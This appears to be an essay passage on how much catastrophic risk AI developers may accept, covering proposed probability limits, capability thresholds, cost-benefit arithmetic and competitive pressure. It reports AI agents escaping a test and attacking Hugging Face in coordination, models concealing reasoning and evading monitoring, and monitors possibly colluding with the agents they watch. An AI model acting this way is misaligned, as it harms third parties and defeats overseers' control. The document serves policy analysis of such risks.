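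### Proposals for a numerical limit

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists behind the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, asked companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million. This is a thousand times stricter than the US benchmark for a large early release of radioactive material, which is one in 100,000 per reactor-year, although Russell described it as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. A stricter limit makes sense if losing control of AI could kill everyone.

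British nuclear regulation suggests two ways to judge Russell's figure, and they give very different answers. If loss of control killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of death from it would be one in 100 million. That is a hundred times below the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable for an individual. But for an accident that kills 100 people, the broadly acceptable frequency is one in 10 million per year, or 0.00001 expected deaths per year. To keep expected deaths that low for an accident that kills 8 billion people, the yearly probability would have to be about

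0.00001 / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15.

Russell's limit is demanding, but it is much more lenient about the deaths of everyone than this extrapolation from a British nuclear accident.

Tegmark, the physicist who found the gap in the argument about the particle collider, wants companies to calculate what he calls the *Compton constant*, the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name comes from Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb when some physicists feared it might ignite the atmosphere. According to an account the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of this had exceeded about three in a million.

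Tegmark and three students tried to make the calculation more rigorous in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in simple games and measured how often the overseers succeeded. When the stronger system had a large advantage, the best success rate in any game was about 52%. Tegmark puts the Compton constant, the probability that a race to build advanced AI ends in losing control of the world, above 90%. The experiments support his concern about oversight, but they don't measure that probability.

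The comparison with Compton also has a weakness. The physicist Hans Bethe later rejected Buck's figure because the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable. Those calculations relied on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of what an advanced AI will do.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give numbers a more limited role in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommend that companies state how likely and how severe a harm they will accept, and use this to set capability thresholds, which specify the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. Companies should then base most decisions on these thresholds, because testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The researchers consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level of risk.

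The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes a similar approach. Companies that sign the voluntary code must define measurable risk tiers based on their models' capabilities, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code does not set a maximum probability, and companies may express their estimates in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses systemic risks under EU law and catastrophic risks under a California law.

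OpenAI has recently proposed a common limit on capability. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki called in November for developers not to cross certain levels until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

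where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model that gave each a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, so the limit would be a value that no developer may go below.

Pachocki named no initial value, and he acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Even a limit based on a perfect measure would restrict capability rather than risk, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how they behave and who can use them.

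### Can anyone estimate the probability of catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can reliably estimate the existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether forecasters are good at judging events this rare. Existing estimates support the objection. Tegmark's is above 90%, while Russell reports that companies have given figures from one in ten to one in three and can't justify any of them.

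A common reply is that anyone who decides whether to release a model is acting on a probability anyway. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model now, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the probability that the release causes one. A release is worthwhile on average only if

p × L < B, or p < B / L.

Suppose a release would bring $10 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Someone who weighs the two and approves the release is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below one in 10,000.

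The reply shows what a decision-maker needs to believe, but it provides no evidence that the belief is true. A company can approve a release without considering L. The formula is still useful because it shows how the answer depends on who decides. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so if it receives the whole benefit, the release is worthwhile for its owners up to a probability of one in 100, a hundred times the limit for society.

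Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a reason not to use a precise estimate of p to approve a release. One can still ask a developer which value of p it would consider too high, since that is a policy choice. The objection also does not show that the probability is low.

### The case for accepting some risk

Complex systems cannot be perfectly safe, as the National Academies report explained, so zero risk cannot be the standard for any highly capable model that people use. This does not show that a particular level of risk is low enough, because society can also decline to use the model. Littlewood and Strigini listed not using the software as an option for aircraft software whose reliability nobody could demonstrate.

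Delaying deployment also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting if we count only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough.

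Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the assumptions. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would cost 6 million lives. The same number of expected deaths would result from a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people with a probability of

6 million / 8 billion = 0.075%.

A year's delay would then save lives on balance if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the reduction would have to exceed 0.75 points. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction. These figures apply only to delaying the technology as a whole. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra did far less harm than that would, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

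Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, estimates that the research needed for mature safety methods could easily take decades on its own. He prefers that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them as they learn, the way they develop products. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, warns against confusing this approach with risk management in mature industries such as nuclear power. His argument for adopting rough commitments early does not show that companies should release dangerous models while those commitments are still rough.

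Supporters of accepting some risk can also point out that society already does so for aircraft, reactors and medical devices. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), however, Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, wants AI companies to measure success as airlines do: "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." In fact, aviation regulators do tolerate crashes, but only below a stated rate, and they can refuse to certify an aircraft. British nuclear operators must reduce even a tolerable risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the FDA weighed IDx-DR's errors against its benefits. An AI developer that wants society to accept some risk on the same terms would have to take on similar obligations.

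Mowshowitz accepts that the right amount of expected damage from training AI is above zero, provided the developer can pay for the damage and does so. He thinks the situation may be very different if the damage has no limit. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, takes a stricter view that developers should guarantee that training will not interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is the developers' problem.

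### Where the comparison with other technologies fails

Aviation became safer largely because people investigated accidents and corrected their causes. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that this method cannot work for a disaster that nobody survives. In The Straits Times' *To slow down or not*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accuses AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The same article quotes Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in August and fears that AI systems that build better AI systems could be catastrophic if their goals are wrong, because nobody knows how to make them safe enough for that work.

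The most obvious reply is that the failures so far have been recoverable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI restricted its training systems and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI says later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Developers can therefore learn from small failures before a large one occurs, as Waymo did with minor crashes.

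This works only if small failures resemble large ones and people notice the small ones. Developers learn less from a model that hides its mistakes, and OpenAI's results show that its models have become harder to monitor. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes an Axios report in which unnamed sources claim that some unreleased models show signs of concealing their reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the claim, but it is consistent with what OpenAI found when it told Astra to evade monitoring.

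The possible size of the harm also matters. A reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable, and a faulty diagnostic program can harm patients. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even that damage would be finite, but extinction would also end all future generations, and people disagree about how much weight those generations deserve. No single limit on the probability of such a loss will satisfy everyone until they agree on its size.

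Releasing a capable model can still be acceptable. Many of its failures, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file, are limited and reversible, and a developer could reasonably accept them at a measured rate for the sake of the model's benefits. But the same model might also cause irreversible harm, so the developer has to show separately that it cannot, or that it is extremely unlikely to.

Critics also object that people exposed to the risk have not consented to it. Airline passengers choose to fly, but people who live near a reactor or walk past a Waymo car have not individually agreed to the risk. Their governments permitted it under public rules, and they can vote for governments that would change those rules. The consent objection is mainly about who has the authority to decide. The US standards for reviewing AI models are secret, and people in other countries have no vote on them, although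 a global catastrophe would affect those people too. OpenAI agrees that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company that holds this view has a reason to support public limits before it builds such a system.

### Five developers over ten years

A small yearly risk adds up when several companies take it. Suppose five developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other and of what happened in earlier years. Over ten years there are 50 chances, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

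1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

Each developer could call its own risk small, but the total risk is about one in 20. Each developer's yearly risk is also 100,000 times Russell's limit.

The assumption that agents act independently is doubtful. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The messages are evidence that the agents influenced each other, because the agents used them to work together. The number of attackers alone doesn't prove this, since 1,200 independent agents, each with a 58% chance of joining, would also produce about 700 attackers. Copies of one model also tend to respond alike even when they can't communicate.

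Suppose a developer arrived at its 0.1% by multiplying three probabilities. There is a 10% chance per year that its agents attempt something catastrophic, a 10% chance that they escape containment and a 10% chance that the monitors miss the attempt:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If the monitors are copies of the same model, they may cooperate with the agents they are supposed to watch. In the worst case, the monitors always fail when containment does, and the developer's yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With five such developers, the probability of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

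1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

Dependence between developers has the opposite effect. If all five have the same flaw and always fail in the same year, there are only ten separate chances for a catastrophe, not 50.

| Yearly risk per developer | Developers fail independently | Developers always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%: safeguards fail independently | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1%: monitoring fails whenever containment does | 39% | 9.6% |

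The table gives the probability of at least one catastrophe in ten years. With each developer's risk held fixed, correlation between developers lowers that probability by concentrating failures in fewer years, but five simultaneous failures would be harder to contain than one. Correlation between the safeguards inside a company is more dangerous because it raises that company's risk. A safety case that multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards should therefore include evidence that they fail for different reasons. The Hugging Face attack suggests that having many agents check each other is not enough.

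These figures are invented, and the true yearly risk could be much lower or higher. It would also change as models and safeguards improve, so assuming a constant rate over ten years is a simplification.

### What competition does to the accepted level

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

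Under the new rule, the amount of risk Anthropic accepts depends partly on how quickly its competitors are progressing. A nuclear operator cannot use competition to justify running an unsafe reactor, but its rivals have to obey the same regulator, whereas an AI company that pauses has no assurance that others will pause too. The argument for Anthropic's change is that if a careful company stops on its own, less careful ones will take its customers and set the pace of development, so the total risk may not fall.

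Whether that is true depends on how the others respond. Suppose one of the five developers stops. Its yearly risk of 0.1% disappears, but each of the other four takes on some extra risk x as it rushes to win the vacant market. The total risk falls only if

4x < 0.1%,

which means that each rival's risk must rise by less than 0.025 percentage points, or a quarter of its original level. If the developer that stopped was twice as careful as the others, with a yearly risk of 0.05%, the limit would be an eighth. The argument against stopping alone is therefore strongest for the most careful company, provided it really is more careful.

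OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown some restraint without a binding agreement, but nobody knows how much faster their rivals moved as a result. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and InfoCom reports that it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

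Every developer can use the same argument. If all five continue because they expect the others to, the total risk stays at about 0.5% a year, even if each would prefer that all of them stop. Only a limit that applies to everyone solves this problem. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such limits on 30 November, with the first threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. Amodei has argued that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

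Parties that agree to a limit in principle still have an incentive to break it once others keep it. The Los Angeles Times lists competition with China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is not legally enforceable. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits and what role governments would have.
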